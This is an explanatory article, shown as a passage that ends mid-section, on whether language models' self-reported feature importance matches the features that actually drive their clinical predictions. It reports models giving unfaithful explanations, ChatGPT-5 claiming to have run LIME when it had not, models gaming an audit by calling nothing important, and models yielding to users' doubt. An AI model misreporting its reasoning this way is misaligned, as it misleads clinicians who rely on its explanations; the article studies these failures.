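# Do language models report the features that drive their predictions? Testing stated importance and comparing it with clinicians' choices

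## Stated, measured and clinician-chosen importance

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text a user gives it, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. If the user describes a patient and asks for the chance that the patient will die in hospital, the model will normally produce a number. If the user then asks which facts about the patient mattered most, the model will normally produce a list, often with a short, sensible-sounding reason for each item.

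A model's list of important features may describe what drove its prediction, but the model generates the list in the same way as any other text, and the list can make good medical sense without doing so. Testing this requires changing a fact in the record, running the model again and seeing whether the prediction changes. Comparing the list with what doctors would have written measures only whether the model and the doctors choose the same features.

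### From a patient record to a predicted risk

Hospitals keep much of a patient's record as a table, which has to be turned into text for a language model. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical method. Its system, Survprompt, turns each group of table entries into a sentence, so that codes for age 67, female, Asian and smoker become a line about a 67-year-old Asian woman who has smoked. It leaves out missing values. The model receives the resulting paragraph with instructions to return 21 survival probabilities, one for every half-year from now to ten years ahead, which the researchers use to calculate an expected survival time. The model gets no training on these patients and no worked examples, which is known as zero-shot prediction.

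The predictions are good enough to take seriously. For lung cancer patients in a public dataset, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol predicted survival time with an average error of 2.35 years, compared with 2.16 for a random survival forest, a statistical model trained on outcomes from the same dataset. The language model was worse than the forest at ranking patients by risk for every cancer type. Its predictions also varied slightly by chance, with an average standard deviation of 0.23 years per patient over three runs on identical input.

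The worked examples throughout use an invented patient in intensive care. The model receives ten features, or items of information, about the patient: age, lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen), blood pressure, respiratory rate, creatinine (a waste product that rises when the kidneys fail), urine output, temperature, white cell count, heart rate and insurance type. It predicts a risk of death of 0.60. Someone then asks the model which five features mattered most, and asks a group of clinicians to choose five for the same patient.

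- The model states, in order: lactate, blood pressure, creatinine, respiratory rate, age.
- The clinicians choose: lactate, blood pressure, creatinine, urine output, respiratory rate.

Most doctors would probably find the model's list reasonable. Neither list shows that lactate, rather than age or even insurance type, produced the 0.60.

### Why a clinician would want reasons

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) argues from earlier research that clinicians need to check a prediction's logic against their own expertise, partly to catch errors. A predicted risk of 0.60 alone gives a doctor no reasoning to check. If the doctor learns that this high risk rests mainly on lactate, they can ask whether the sample was old or came from the wrong patient.

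American law also gives developers a reason to explain their software's recommendations. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software has fallen outside the legal definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the criteria. One criterion, as quoted in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), concerns software meant to let a health professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

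Both purposes require the reasons on the screen to be the ones the prediction depended on. If they are not, the doctor could check the lactate value, find it correct, and become more confident in a prediction that would have been the same without that value.

### Four meanings of "important"

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using one word for four things.

- *Stated importance* is what the model reports when someone asks which features mattered, whether as a list, a ranking or numerical weights.
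- *Measured importance* is how much the model's own prediction changes when someone removes or alters a feature and runs the model again.
- *Outcome-model importance* is how much a feature matters to a separate statistical model that researchers have trained on what happened to past patients.
- *The clinicians' list* contains the features that clinicians choose as important, for the task in general or for one patient. Different clinicians may choose differently.

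A researcher can compare any two of these, and studies exist that compare most of them. The pairings are not interchangeable.

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Stated and measured | Does the model report the features its prediction depends on? |
| Stated and clinicians' list | Does the model report the features clinicians would name? |
| Stated and outcome-model | Does the model report features that help to predict outcomes in past data? |
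| Measured and clinicians' list | Does the prediction depend on the features clinicians would name? |
| Measured and outcome-model | Does the prediction depend on the same features as a model trained on outcomes? |
| Clinicians' list and outcome-model | Do clinicians name the features that help to predict outcomes in past data? |

Only comparing stated with measured importance tests whether the model's report is true of the model. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for loans in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*. They had three language models estimate the probability that borrowers would repay, and asked each model whether each feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all. They then estimated each feature's effect on the predictions using SHAP, a family of methods that averages a feature's contribution over different orders of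 adding features. They did the same for LightGBM, a conventional model that they trained on past loans.

All three language models stated that a high debt-to-income ratio counts against the borrower. The predictions of LightGBM, the trained model, followed that pattern, but in the language model Gemma-2-9B, high ratios raised the estimated chance of repayment. Gemma's stated answer therefore matched LightGBM's predictions, and presumably what most lenders would say, but misdescribed Gemma's own predictions. Checking the answer against LightGBM would not have revealed this error.

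This result covers one feature in one model, and the SHAP estimates are rough because they use 250 loans and four feature orders per loan. AlMarri and colleagues also asked about each feature in general terms, without showing the model a particular borrower. For the other feature they examined closely, the lender's credit sub-grade, the stated and measured directions agreed. Still, one clear case is enough to show that the same answer can pass one comparison and fail the other.

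Zambrano Chaves and colleagues compared measured importance with outcome-model importance. They gave GPT-5.6-Sol one category of information at a time about lung cancer patients. In the public dataset, disease state alone (stage, progression and the like) gave an average error of 2.39 years, almost as low as the 2.35 years with all the information. They conclude that the language model prioritises clinical information much as the specialised forest does. That seems fair for the broad pattern but less so for the detail, because in their second dataset, from a US hospital network, the language model did worst with metastases alone and the forest did worst with treatment alone. Their experiment measured the accuracy of the predictions, which is related to how far the predictions moved but is not the same. They did not compare the results with any reasons the model gave, so the experiment did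 not test whether such reasons would be true.

Even in a model trained on outcomes, a feature's importance depends on how credit is assigned. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a simple linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, deliberately leaving out body mass index. One method gave body mass index zero credit because the model never used it. Another gave it some credit because it is correlated with features the model did use. They argue that the first method is better for explaining a particular model, while the second may be better for learning about a disease.

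The same puzzle could arise with the invented patient. Urine output and creatinine both reflect how well the kidneys work. If creatinine already supplies the information in urine output, removing urine output might not change the model's 0.60 at all. The model's list would then be accurate without urine output, even though clinicians have good reason to include it in theirs.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

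*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) largely popularized the standard terms for this distinction, crediting the definitions to earlier authors. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led the model to its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. The paper treats a plausible but unfaithful explanation as the worst combination, and gives the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the persuasive explanation accompanying it for the model's actual reasoning.

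Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude answer keys written by people, because a key records what the model should have relied on, not what it did rely on. A clinicians' list of important features is such a key. It can help show whether a model's stated reasons look right to experts, but those reasons could match the list perfectly even if the model relied on something foolish.

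An explanation can improve users' decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that looked better, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights did not show what drove the predictions.

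They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read simplifies what the model did, so a critic can always find a case where it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a kind of explanation is, and for which models and inputs.

The distinction is still standard. A recent thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), adds that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they depend on proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. From here on, "faithfulness" means one such proxy, the match between stated and measured importance in the same model, which is narrower than the original definition. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) apply the distinction to medical exam questions in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. They note that deleting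 a concept from the input shows how the output changes, but not what happens inside the model.

### What clinicians prefer, and whose prediction the text explains

Clinicians seem to like reasons in plain prose. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) showed 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, four kinds of explanation for predictions of death in hospital. Fifteen ranked free-text reasons first, and twelve preferred LIME, which highlights words whose removal or alteration shifts the prediction. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), 63 surgeons and physicians were more willing to accept software's advice on ordering blood before surgery when it came with a clinical explanation than when it came alone or with SHAP values. Haas and colleagues interviewed 15 heart specialists and other cardiovascular professionals, who mostly preferred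 SHAP charts, but free text was not among their options.

These studies are small, and they measure plausibility. In the survey by Hou and Wang, 15 participants described the free-text reasons as accurate, a theme the researchers defined as fitting clinicians' expectations and ways of thinking. The participants could not know whether the reasons accurately described how the model made its predictions.

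GPT-4 wrote those reasons, but a separate model, UmlsBERT, had made the predictions. GPT-4 received the patient's admission note and the predicted outcome, and wrote the best reasons it could for and against that outcome. Explaining another model's prediction is a different task from reporting on one's own. Unless the explaining model also receives measurements of the predicting model, it can only guess how that model got from the patient's data to its prediction.

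Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, tested how well a language model could guess which features drove another model's predictions. They trained XGBoost, a conventional model, to predict death in intensive care, and gave a small language model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, the patient's data and XGBoost's predicted risk. On 14 cases, the explanations scored 0.67 out of 1 for plausibility on an automated measure. Their overlap with the three features that contributed most to XGBoost's prediction averaged only 0.17 out of 1, and half of the explanations named none of the three. When Zhu and colleagues split the work into four steps, one of which applied clinical guidelines, plausibility rose to 0.70 and overlap fell to 0.08, but 14 cases are too few to give these changes much weight. A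 stronger language model might well do better, but it would still have to guess which features XGBoost relied on.

A convincing explanation can do harm when the prediction is wrong. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to tell melanoma from harmless moles with help from an image classifier. For some participants, GPT-4V, a language model that can also process images, explained the classifier's prediction. When the classifier was wrong, its advice lowered participants' accuracy by 14.6 percentage points without an explanation and by 21.1 points with one from GPT-4V. In one case the classifier mistook a mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V supported the error by describing the mole's two halves as not matching. Primary care doctors, who did a separate and harder task, were much better at resisting the classifier's errors.

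None of these narration studies can settle whether a language model reports its own reasons faithfully, because the language model did not make the predictions it explained. In the invented patient example, one model produces both the prediction of 0.60 and the list of five features. The list is therefore a claim about the model's own behaviour, and anyone who can edit the record and rerun the model can test it.

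## How models are asked which features mattered

After the model made its prediction for the invented patient, it was asked to name the five features that mattered most for that patient. A researcher could instead have asked for reasons in prose, a weight for every feature, or the features that usually matter in intensive care. The same model can give different answers to these questions, and not every answer is a claim about its prediction of 0.60.

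### The task in general or one patient

In *LLM-Select*, Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024) asked GPT-4 and some weaker models to score the importance of features without seeing any records or making predictions. They gave the models the name of one feature, such as blood pressure, and the name of an outcome, such as heart failure, and asked for a score from 0 to 1. They then trained conventional models on the highest-scoring features. On intensive care data with about 3,000 features, the 30% that GPT-4 scored highest worked about as well as those chosen by HSIC-Lasso, a statistical method with access to the data.

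Even the models of that time, then, were good at identifying which measurements generally go with which diseases. This makes a stated list hard to interpret. When asked about the invented patient, a model could name lactate, blood pressure and creatinine because they usually matter in intensive care, regardless of what produced the 0.60. The meaning of the general scores is also unclear. Jeong and colleagues compared them with six standard measures of importance, including SHAP values and simple correlation, and found that the scores did not consistently match any one measure.

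An easy control is to ask the model which features matter in general, in a separate conversation that describes no patient. If it lists the same five features there as it does for every patient, its lists don't show why one prediction differed from another. They could still be true, since the model may rely on the same features for everyone.

In *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations*, Li, Xu and Li (2025) asked models to predict outcomes for many rows of a table, such as whether breast cancer would recur, and then to rank the features for the whole table. They compared this ranking with the loss of accuracy when they removed each feature from every row. The ranking is a claim about the overall pattern of the model's own predictions, so temperature, for example, could rank low and still decide the prediction for one very cold patient.

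### The form of the answer

| Form | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Free rationale | Reasons in the model's own terms, including combinations of features | How much each reason mattered, and often which feature it refers to |
| Top-five list | Which features the model puts first | Whether the fifth mattered at all, or whether a sixth did |
| Full ranking | The claimed order of all features | The size of the gaps, or where importance drops to nothing |
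| Weights | The claimed relative size of each effect | Whether the feature raised or lowered the risk |
| Directions of effect | Whether each feature supposedly raised or lowered the risk | How much it did so |

Free-text rationales are hard to score, but they can carry information about a model's behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), reading a model's explanations raised other models' accuracy in predicting its behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best-performing models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

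Asking for a fixed number of features creates errors. Suppose lactate alone produced the 0.60. A model asked for five features must still name four others, and a researcher who tests them will find that all four claims are false. If seven features mattered, the model must leave out two.

Both problems may affect the results in *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026), which asked Claude, GPT and Gemini models for the top three features behind each decision, then changed the features one at a time. In one task, the models rated the risk of user requests to a chatbot, each containing three or four risky passages. Removing the passage for the third-ranked feature changed the rating in only about 22% of trials. In the other task, the models matched clients to financial advisers using 18 features. In 57.6% of responses, changing at least one unlisted feature altered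 the recommendation more often than changing the weakest of the three listed. That figure probably overstates the omissions somewhat, because it compares the strongest of the 15 unlisted features with the weakest of the three listed, and each feature was tested in only three trials.

Asking a model to rank every feature removes the cut-off but does not guarantee a correct order. When GPT-5.4 ranked all 18 features for 40 clients, the average effect on the recommendation fell from 0.359 for the third-ranked feature to 0.208 for the fourth, on a scale where 1 means the recommendation changed in every trial. But in 55% of responses, at least one feature ranked below third had a larger effect than the weakest of the top three.

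Another option is to let the model choose how many features to list. The prompt in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) asks the model to list only the topics in a news article that it considers relevant, with weights that sum to 100. A model can put all 100 points on one topic. But the weights are shares, so they sum to 100 even if nothing in the article affected the prediction much.

Weights without a defined unit are even harder to check. If a model gives a feature a weight of 8 on a scale from 1 to 10, for example, the scale doesn't define how far the predicted risk should move. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has models score every factor from 0 to 1 and compares each score with the proportion of replacements that change the answer. A score of 0.7 should therefore mean that 70% of replacements change the answer.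 For a predicted risk, the model could be asked how many percentage points the 0.60 would fall if lactate were normal.

Scoring every feature has another advantage. Zhang and colleagues show mathematically that if a tester mostly checks the features a model calls important, and penalises errors, the model can do better by calling nothing important. Measurement noise means that even an honest score is penalised, while a feature scored zero is unlikely to be checked. Five commercial models followed this incentive when the researchers told them the payoffs. Testers can remedy this by choosing at least some of the features to check without looking at the model's answer. The incentive isn't a concern for a one-off question with no reward, but it would matter if developers trained models on such scores.

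Claims about direction, meaning whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, are the easiest to test and can reveal errors that don't show up in a list of important features. In the loan study by AlMarri and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B made an error about debt-to-income ratio that only the question about direction could reveal.

### Before, with or after the prediction

A language model writes from left to right, and each word can depend only on what comes before it, so reasons can influence a prediction only if the model writes them first. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that an explanation written after the prediction can still accurately describe how the model decided. Reasons written before the prediction may also be inaccurate, since the model may list five and then rely on a sixth.

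A prompt that asks for the prediction and the important features in one reply still has to put one first. The template in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* puts the weights before the prediction, whereas Bolla and colleagues had models answer the medical question and then cite five concepts.

Asking a model for reasons can also change its prediction. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites earlier studies in which asking for an explanation made models less accurate. Siegel and colleagues found that models tended to be more confident when they explained before predicting. Suppose the model puts the invented patient's risk at 0.60 without a request for reasons and 0.50 with one. A hospital that normally runs the model without the request would use the 0.60 prediction but read reasons for the 0.50 prediction. Running the model with and without the request shows whether the prediction changes.

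Asking which features mattered after the model has made its prediction doesn't affect the prediction, but the question can go in the same conversation or a fresh one. In the same conversation, the model has the 0.60 in its context and may give reasons that fit that number. In a fresh conversation with the record and the number, it has to explain a number that could have come from any source, which is close to explaining another model's predictions, as described earlier. In a fresh conversation with only the record, it can only name features that would matter for such a patient. The same conversation is probably the best choice for a claim about this prediction, with a fresh one as a control.

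In a longer conversation, the model may also give way to the user. *A Pilot Study on Doubt Robustness of LLMs in Clinical Prediction Explanation* (2026) tested this by asking models to explain predictions of death in hospital and say whether they agreed with them, then expressing doubt. Models trained to follow instructions often reversed their stance, and models with stronger reasoning were only somewhat steadier. The predictions appear to have come from a separate model, and the reversals concerned agreement with the prediction, not the list of features, so the pilot does not show that feature lists change in the same way. Even so, the risk is reason enough to collect the list before expressing any doubt to the model.

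### When two formats disagree

Researchers can check a stated list of important features without running any tests on the input by asking the same model for a *counterfactual*, an edited record for which it would have made a different prediction. The features it edits should normally be among those it listed as important.

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, made this comparison for entity resolution, the data management task of deciding whether two records, such as two shop listings for a camera, describe the same thing. Each model gave its decision, an importance score for every feature and a counterfactual in a single reply. The researchers then calculated the share of the total importance score that fell on the features the counterfactual changed.

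For the invented patient, suppose the model gives lactate 40 points out of 100, blood pressure 25, creatinine 15, respiratory rate 10 and age 10. When asked for an edited record with a low risk, it changes only age and respiratory rate. Those two features together have 20 points, so the share is 0.20.

Averaged over the datasets, with each whole field of a record treated as a feature, the shares were:

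| Model, as labelled in the results | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Ten worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

The first two labels may be swapped. In their discussion, Teofili and colleagues say that Claude had the better agreement and that worked examples helped Claude but not ChatGPT-5, which fits the figures only if the rows are swapped. Either way, agreement depended heavily on the model and, for two of the three, on the prompt. A stricter measure, the proportion of edited fields among the model's top-scoring ones, ranged from 0.01 to 0.45. When the models scored single words instead of fields, no share exceeded 0.25.

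A high share in these figures is weak evidence of agreement, because a counterfactual that rewrote every field would score a perfect 1. A low share is not always a contradiction, since several features might each be able to flip the decision and the model has to edit only one. A mismatch also doesn't show which answer is wrong. When Teofili and colleagues applied the field-level counterfactuals and ran the models again, the decision flipped in only 63% to 81% of cases on average, so the counterfactuals were often wrong.

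The importance scores also changed with the prompt. For Claude and Llama, the rank correlation between the scores from two prompts was often between 0 and 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6.

Asking the models how they had arrived at the scores did not help much. Claude described a rule of thumb and said it had not run a formal method. ChatGPT-5 mostly claimed to have run LIME, the word-highlighting method described earlier, but it had not made the many extra predictions that LIME requires. In several replies it admitted that its numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Llama named different methods for different records.

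### From free text to named features

Before anyone can test a free rationale, they have to convert it into a list of features, and how they do this can decide the result. Suppose the model explains the 0.60 by writing that the patient has septic shock, with failing kidneys and laboured breathing. A strict reader would list no features, because the rationale names none of the ten in the record. A generous reader could list seven: lactate, blood pressure, temperature and white cell count for the shock, creatinine and urine output for the kidneys, and respiratory rate for the breathing.

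- *Synonyms* are the simplest problem. Siegel and colleagues inserted a word into the input and counted it as mentioned only if the explanation contained that word or another form of it. This works for an unusual adjective, but in medicine it would miss "hypotension" as a mention of low blood pressure.
- *Inferred diagnoses* are harder, because septic shock is a conclusion that the model drew from several features. Nobody can delete it from a record that does not contain it, and the text does not show which features led to it.
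- *Grouped variables* cause trouble in both directions. "Vital signs" could cover four of the ten features, while one clinical idea may occupy several columns of a table. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, faced the second case with loans, where home ownership had become four columns (mortgage, own, rent and other). They added up the columns' contributions before ranking the features.

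Using a model's stated scores for words to infer its scores for whole fields is risky. Teofili and colleagues ranked fields by the average score a model gave to the words in each one, then by the scores the same model gave to whole fields. The two rankings often had almost no correlation.

It is safest for researchers to write the rules for matching a model's answers to input features before seeing any results. The rules should specify which synonyms count, which features each diagnosis covers, and which features form a group. Researchers should also code explicit and inferred mentions separately, so that readers can see whether the finding depends on including the inferred ones. If a model's answer lists "kidney function" as important, the fair test is to change creatinine and urine output together.

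Giving the model a fixed set of feature names avoids most of this work. Pawar and colleagues measured the share of the three listed positions that changed when they repeated a question. With free wording, the share was 0.929 for the adviser task and 0.858 for the risk task. With fixed names, it fell to 0.235 and 0.240, partly because a paraphrase no longer counts as a change. However, fixed names prevent the model from reporting a reason outside the set, such as how frail the patient seems from the record as a whole. It may be worth also collecting a free-text rationale to find out what the fixed names leave out.

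### Asking more than once

Even with fixed names, almost a quarter of the positions changed when the model was asked again, so a single list is only one of the lists the model might have given. Bolla and colleagues asked the models each question ten times and also found low overlap between the concepts cited in different runs.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a formula to measure this variation. If a model credits a feature in a fraction *f* of runs, two runs chosen at random disagree about it with probability 2*f*(1 − *f*). If the invented patient's lactate appears in all ten lists, the probability is 0. If age appears in five of the ten, it is 0.5, and whether age counts as a stated feature depends on which run the researcher keeps. Averaged over all concepts, the disagreement was 11.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, 7.7% for the larger Qwen3.5-27B and 6.2%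 for Gemma-4-12B. A low average can hide large disagreement about some features, because features that a model always or never credits add nothing to it.

Ten runs per patient seems a reasonable minimum, with the feature names in a different order each time in case the order affects the answer. Researchers can record the fraction of runs that name each feature, or the average and spread of its weight. Asking in a second format, such as weights alongside a top-five list, shows whether the answer depends on the format. Even a consistent list may not be faithful, because, as Pawar and colleagues note, a model may return the same ranking every time while its output depends more on other features.

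## Measuring which features change a prediction

A researcher can check a stated list against the model's behaviour by removing or changing a feature in the record, running the model again, and measuring how far the predicted risk moves from 0.60.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a large family of such methods. They differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they track, and how they turn the results into a score for each feature. These choices can change how important a feature appears. For the invented patient, creatinine looks almost irrelevant under one method and fairly important under another.

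### Removing or replacing one feature

The simplest experiment deletes one feature and leaves the other nine in place. If *r* is the predicted risk, then:

effect of removing a feature = *r*(full record) − *r*(record without that feature)

Removing lactate takes the invented patient's risk from 0.60 to 0.42, an effect of 0.18. Doing the same for every feature in turn gives:

| Feature removed | New risk | Fall in risk |
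|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Age | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Insurance type | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Blood pressure | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Respiratory rate | 0.57 | 0.03 |
| Temperature | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| Creatinine | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Urine output | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| White cell count | 0.60 | 0 |
| Heart rate | 0.60 | 0 |

Insurance type has the third-largest effect, although neither the model nor the clinicians listed it. For another patient, removing a reassuring value could raise the predicted risk, which would make the effect negative. It's best to rank features by the size of the effect but also record its sign.

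Replacement changes the feature to another realistic value instead of deleting it. If the researcher tries several values, the effect is the average:

effect of replacing a feature = *r*(full record) − average *r* over the records with a new value

Removing a patient's lactate from the input shows what the model predicts without that value. Replacing a high lactate with a normal one shows what it predicts when the lactate is normal. Replacement will often have the larger effect, because a normal result is reassuring in a way that a missing one isn't.

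The result also depends on the replacement value. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (2026) takes replacement values from a single reference case, built from population averages or the most common categories. If the invented patient's temperature equaled the reference temperature, replacing it would change nothing, and temperature would seem unimportant even if the model relied on it. Trying several values makes this less likely.

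Researchers can also vary one factor at a time over its whole range, for example by running the model with lactate at 1, 2, 4 and 8 millimoles per litre and keeping everything else fixed. The curve shows the direction of the effect and whether it begins only above some level. A study of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, uses this design.

### Changed answers, probabilities and distributions

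Suppose the hospital's software raises an alarm for any risk above 0.50. The alarm stops when the researcher removes lactate (risk 0.42) or age (0.50), but not when they remove insurance type (0.52). If the researcher counts only changed answers, age matters and insurance type doesn't, even though their effects differ by only 0.02. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) also objects that this method counts a change from 49% to 51% as an effect, but not a change from 1% to 49%.

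Tracking the probability avoids this problem. The researcher can use the number the model writes or, where the developer gives access, the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Written numbers are easier to get but may be coarse. If a model rounds its risks to the nearest 0.05, most effects of 0.01 or 0.02 will not show up in the written number.

Some predictions have more than two possible outcomes, and then the researcher has to compare whole distributions. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.60 chance of dying, 0.30 of going home and 0.10 of going to a nursing home. Without one of the features, it gives 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30. The risk of death hasn't moved, but the prediction clearly has. *The Probabilities Also Matter* measures such shifts with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes:

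½ × (0 + 0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20

With only two outcomes, this distance is the size of the change in probability. Removing lactate from the invented record gives ½ × (0.18 + 0.18) = 0.18, the same as before. The distance has no sign, so it can't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk.

### Effect on the output and effect on accuracy

A feature can change a prediction without making it more accurate. If the invented patient survives, removing insurance type moves the prediction closer to the truth, from 0.60 to 0.52, so including it changed the output by 0.08 and made the prediction less accurate. A test of faithfulness has to measure the effect on the output, because the model's list is a claim about what drove the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right.

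The feature-group experiment by Zambrano Chaves and colleagues, described earlier, measured accuracy using both the error in years and a concordance index, which is roughly how often the model correctly picks which of two patients will die sooner. An index of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the index for each group of features, for 1,562 lung cancer patients from the public dataset and 3,307 from the hospital network.

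| Features given | GPT-5.6-Sol, public | Forest, public | GPT-5.6-Sol, network | Forest, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Disease state only | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Metastases only | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Demographics only | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Treatment only | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Genomics only | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Pathology only | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

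In the public dataset, the language model scored 0.47 with pathology alone (95% interval 0.45 to 0.49). The score should have been about 0.5 if pathology had no effect on the predictions, so pathology probably did affect them, but made them slightly worse than chance. Pathology would therefore look useless if we measured only accuracy, even though we could detect its effect by measuring changes in the model's output.

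The table also shows that a feature's importance depends on the dataset. For both models, metastases were informative in the public dataset but almost uninformative in the hospital network's data, probably because the public dataset recorded eight categories of spread and the hospital network recorded only spread to the central nervous system.

Keeping only one group of features shows how well it predicts alone, whereas removing it shows what the rest of the record cannot make up for. Disease state alone scored 0.70 and metastases alone 0.68, compared with 0.72 for the full record. The two groups must overlap heavily, since stage 4 cancer is by definition cancer that has spread. Removing either group from the full record might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, even though each looks important alone.

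### Features that can stand in for each other

The same kind of overlap explains the low score for creatinine in the invented record, because the model can fall back on urine output when creatinine is missing. Removing both together lowers the risk by 0.14:

| Kidney features in the record | Risk |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 |
| Creatinine only | 0.59 |
| Urine output only | 0.59 |
| Neither | 0.46 |

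The two single effects add up to 0.02, a seventh of the joint effect. Together, the kidney features matter more than age. *TempShap* (2026) shows the problem with artificial data in which two features are equally noisy copies of one signal. Removing one feature at a time captured only about half of the pair's joint value.

Removing features in groups solves this if the researcher knows which features belong together. Medical knowledge suggests many of the groups, but a model might also use unexpected features as substitutes for each other. Ten features form 45 possible pairs to test, plus larger groups.

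The Shapley value deals with overlap by averaging. It imagines adding the features to an empty record one by one, records how much each changes the prediction when it arrives, and averages over all possible orders. For the kidney pair, with the other eight features held in place, there are only two orders:

- If creatinine comes first, it raises the risk from 0.46 to 0.59, a contribution of 0.13. Urine output then raises it to 0.60, a contribution of 0.01.
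- If urine output comes first, it contributes 0.13 and creatinine contributes 0.01.

Each feature's Shapley value is (0.13 + 0.01) ÷ 2 = 0.07, and the two values add up to the joint effect of 0.14.

For *n* features the general formula is:

φ(*i*) = sum over all subsets *S* without *i* of [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ÷ *n*! ] × [ *r*(*S* with *i*) − *r*(*S*) ]

Here |*S*| is the number of features in the subset. The factorials count the orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. With ten features, the subsets of each size, from zero to nine, together get a tenth of the total weight. Single removal measures only the comparison with the full record, which therefore makes up a tenth of the average. A full calculation for the invented patient would also include records without lactate, age or other features, and it might not give exactly 0.07 for the kidney features.

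Removing one feature at a time can also overstate the features' effects. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, give the example of two features that do nothing alone but produce an output of 1 together. Removing either one takes the output to 0, so each gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to twice the real effect. A model might behave like this if it raised its estimate of a patient's risk only when low blood pressure and high lactate appeared together. Shapley values give each feature ½, but they don't show that the effect came from the combination. The researcher has to compare the joint effect with the effect of each feature alone to find that out.

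When a model is deterministic, Shapley values add up to the difference between its prediction for the full record and its prediction for an empty one. Naudot and colleagues show that random variation can make this sum wrong. The calculation uses the prediction for each subset of features several times, adding it in some places and subtracting it in others. If the model is run again each time, the predictions differ slightly and don't cancel. Storing and reusing one result for each subset restores the sum but doesn't make a noisy result more accurate, so it's better to average several runs and store the average.

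Single removal is better suited to some questions. *MinShap* (2026) points out that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it is redundant given all the others. Urine output has a value of 0.07 within the kidney pair, yet the patient's prediction would have been 0.59 without it. The 0.07 is more helpful for judging whether the model used information about the kidneys, but to find out whether a mistake in the urine measurement could explain the high risk, it is better to change that measurement and check the new prediction.

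### How TabSHAP works

TabSHAP adapts these ideas to language models that classify rows of a table. In *TABSHAP*, Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026) tested it on an eight-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on two datasets, one about income and one about heart disease. The heart disease data has 1,025 records with 13 features each, such as chest pain type, resting blood pressure and cholesterol.

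TabSHAP writes each feature as a name and a value, such as "age:50", and removes a feature by deleting both without inserting a replacement. Deleting fragments of text could leave a name without a value or turn an age of 50 into 0, and the prediction might then change because of the corrupted text rather than the missing feature.

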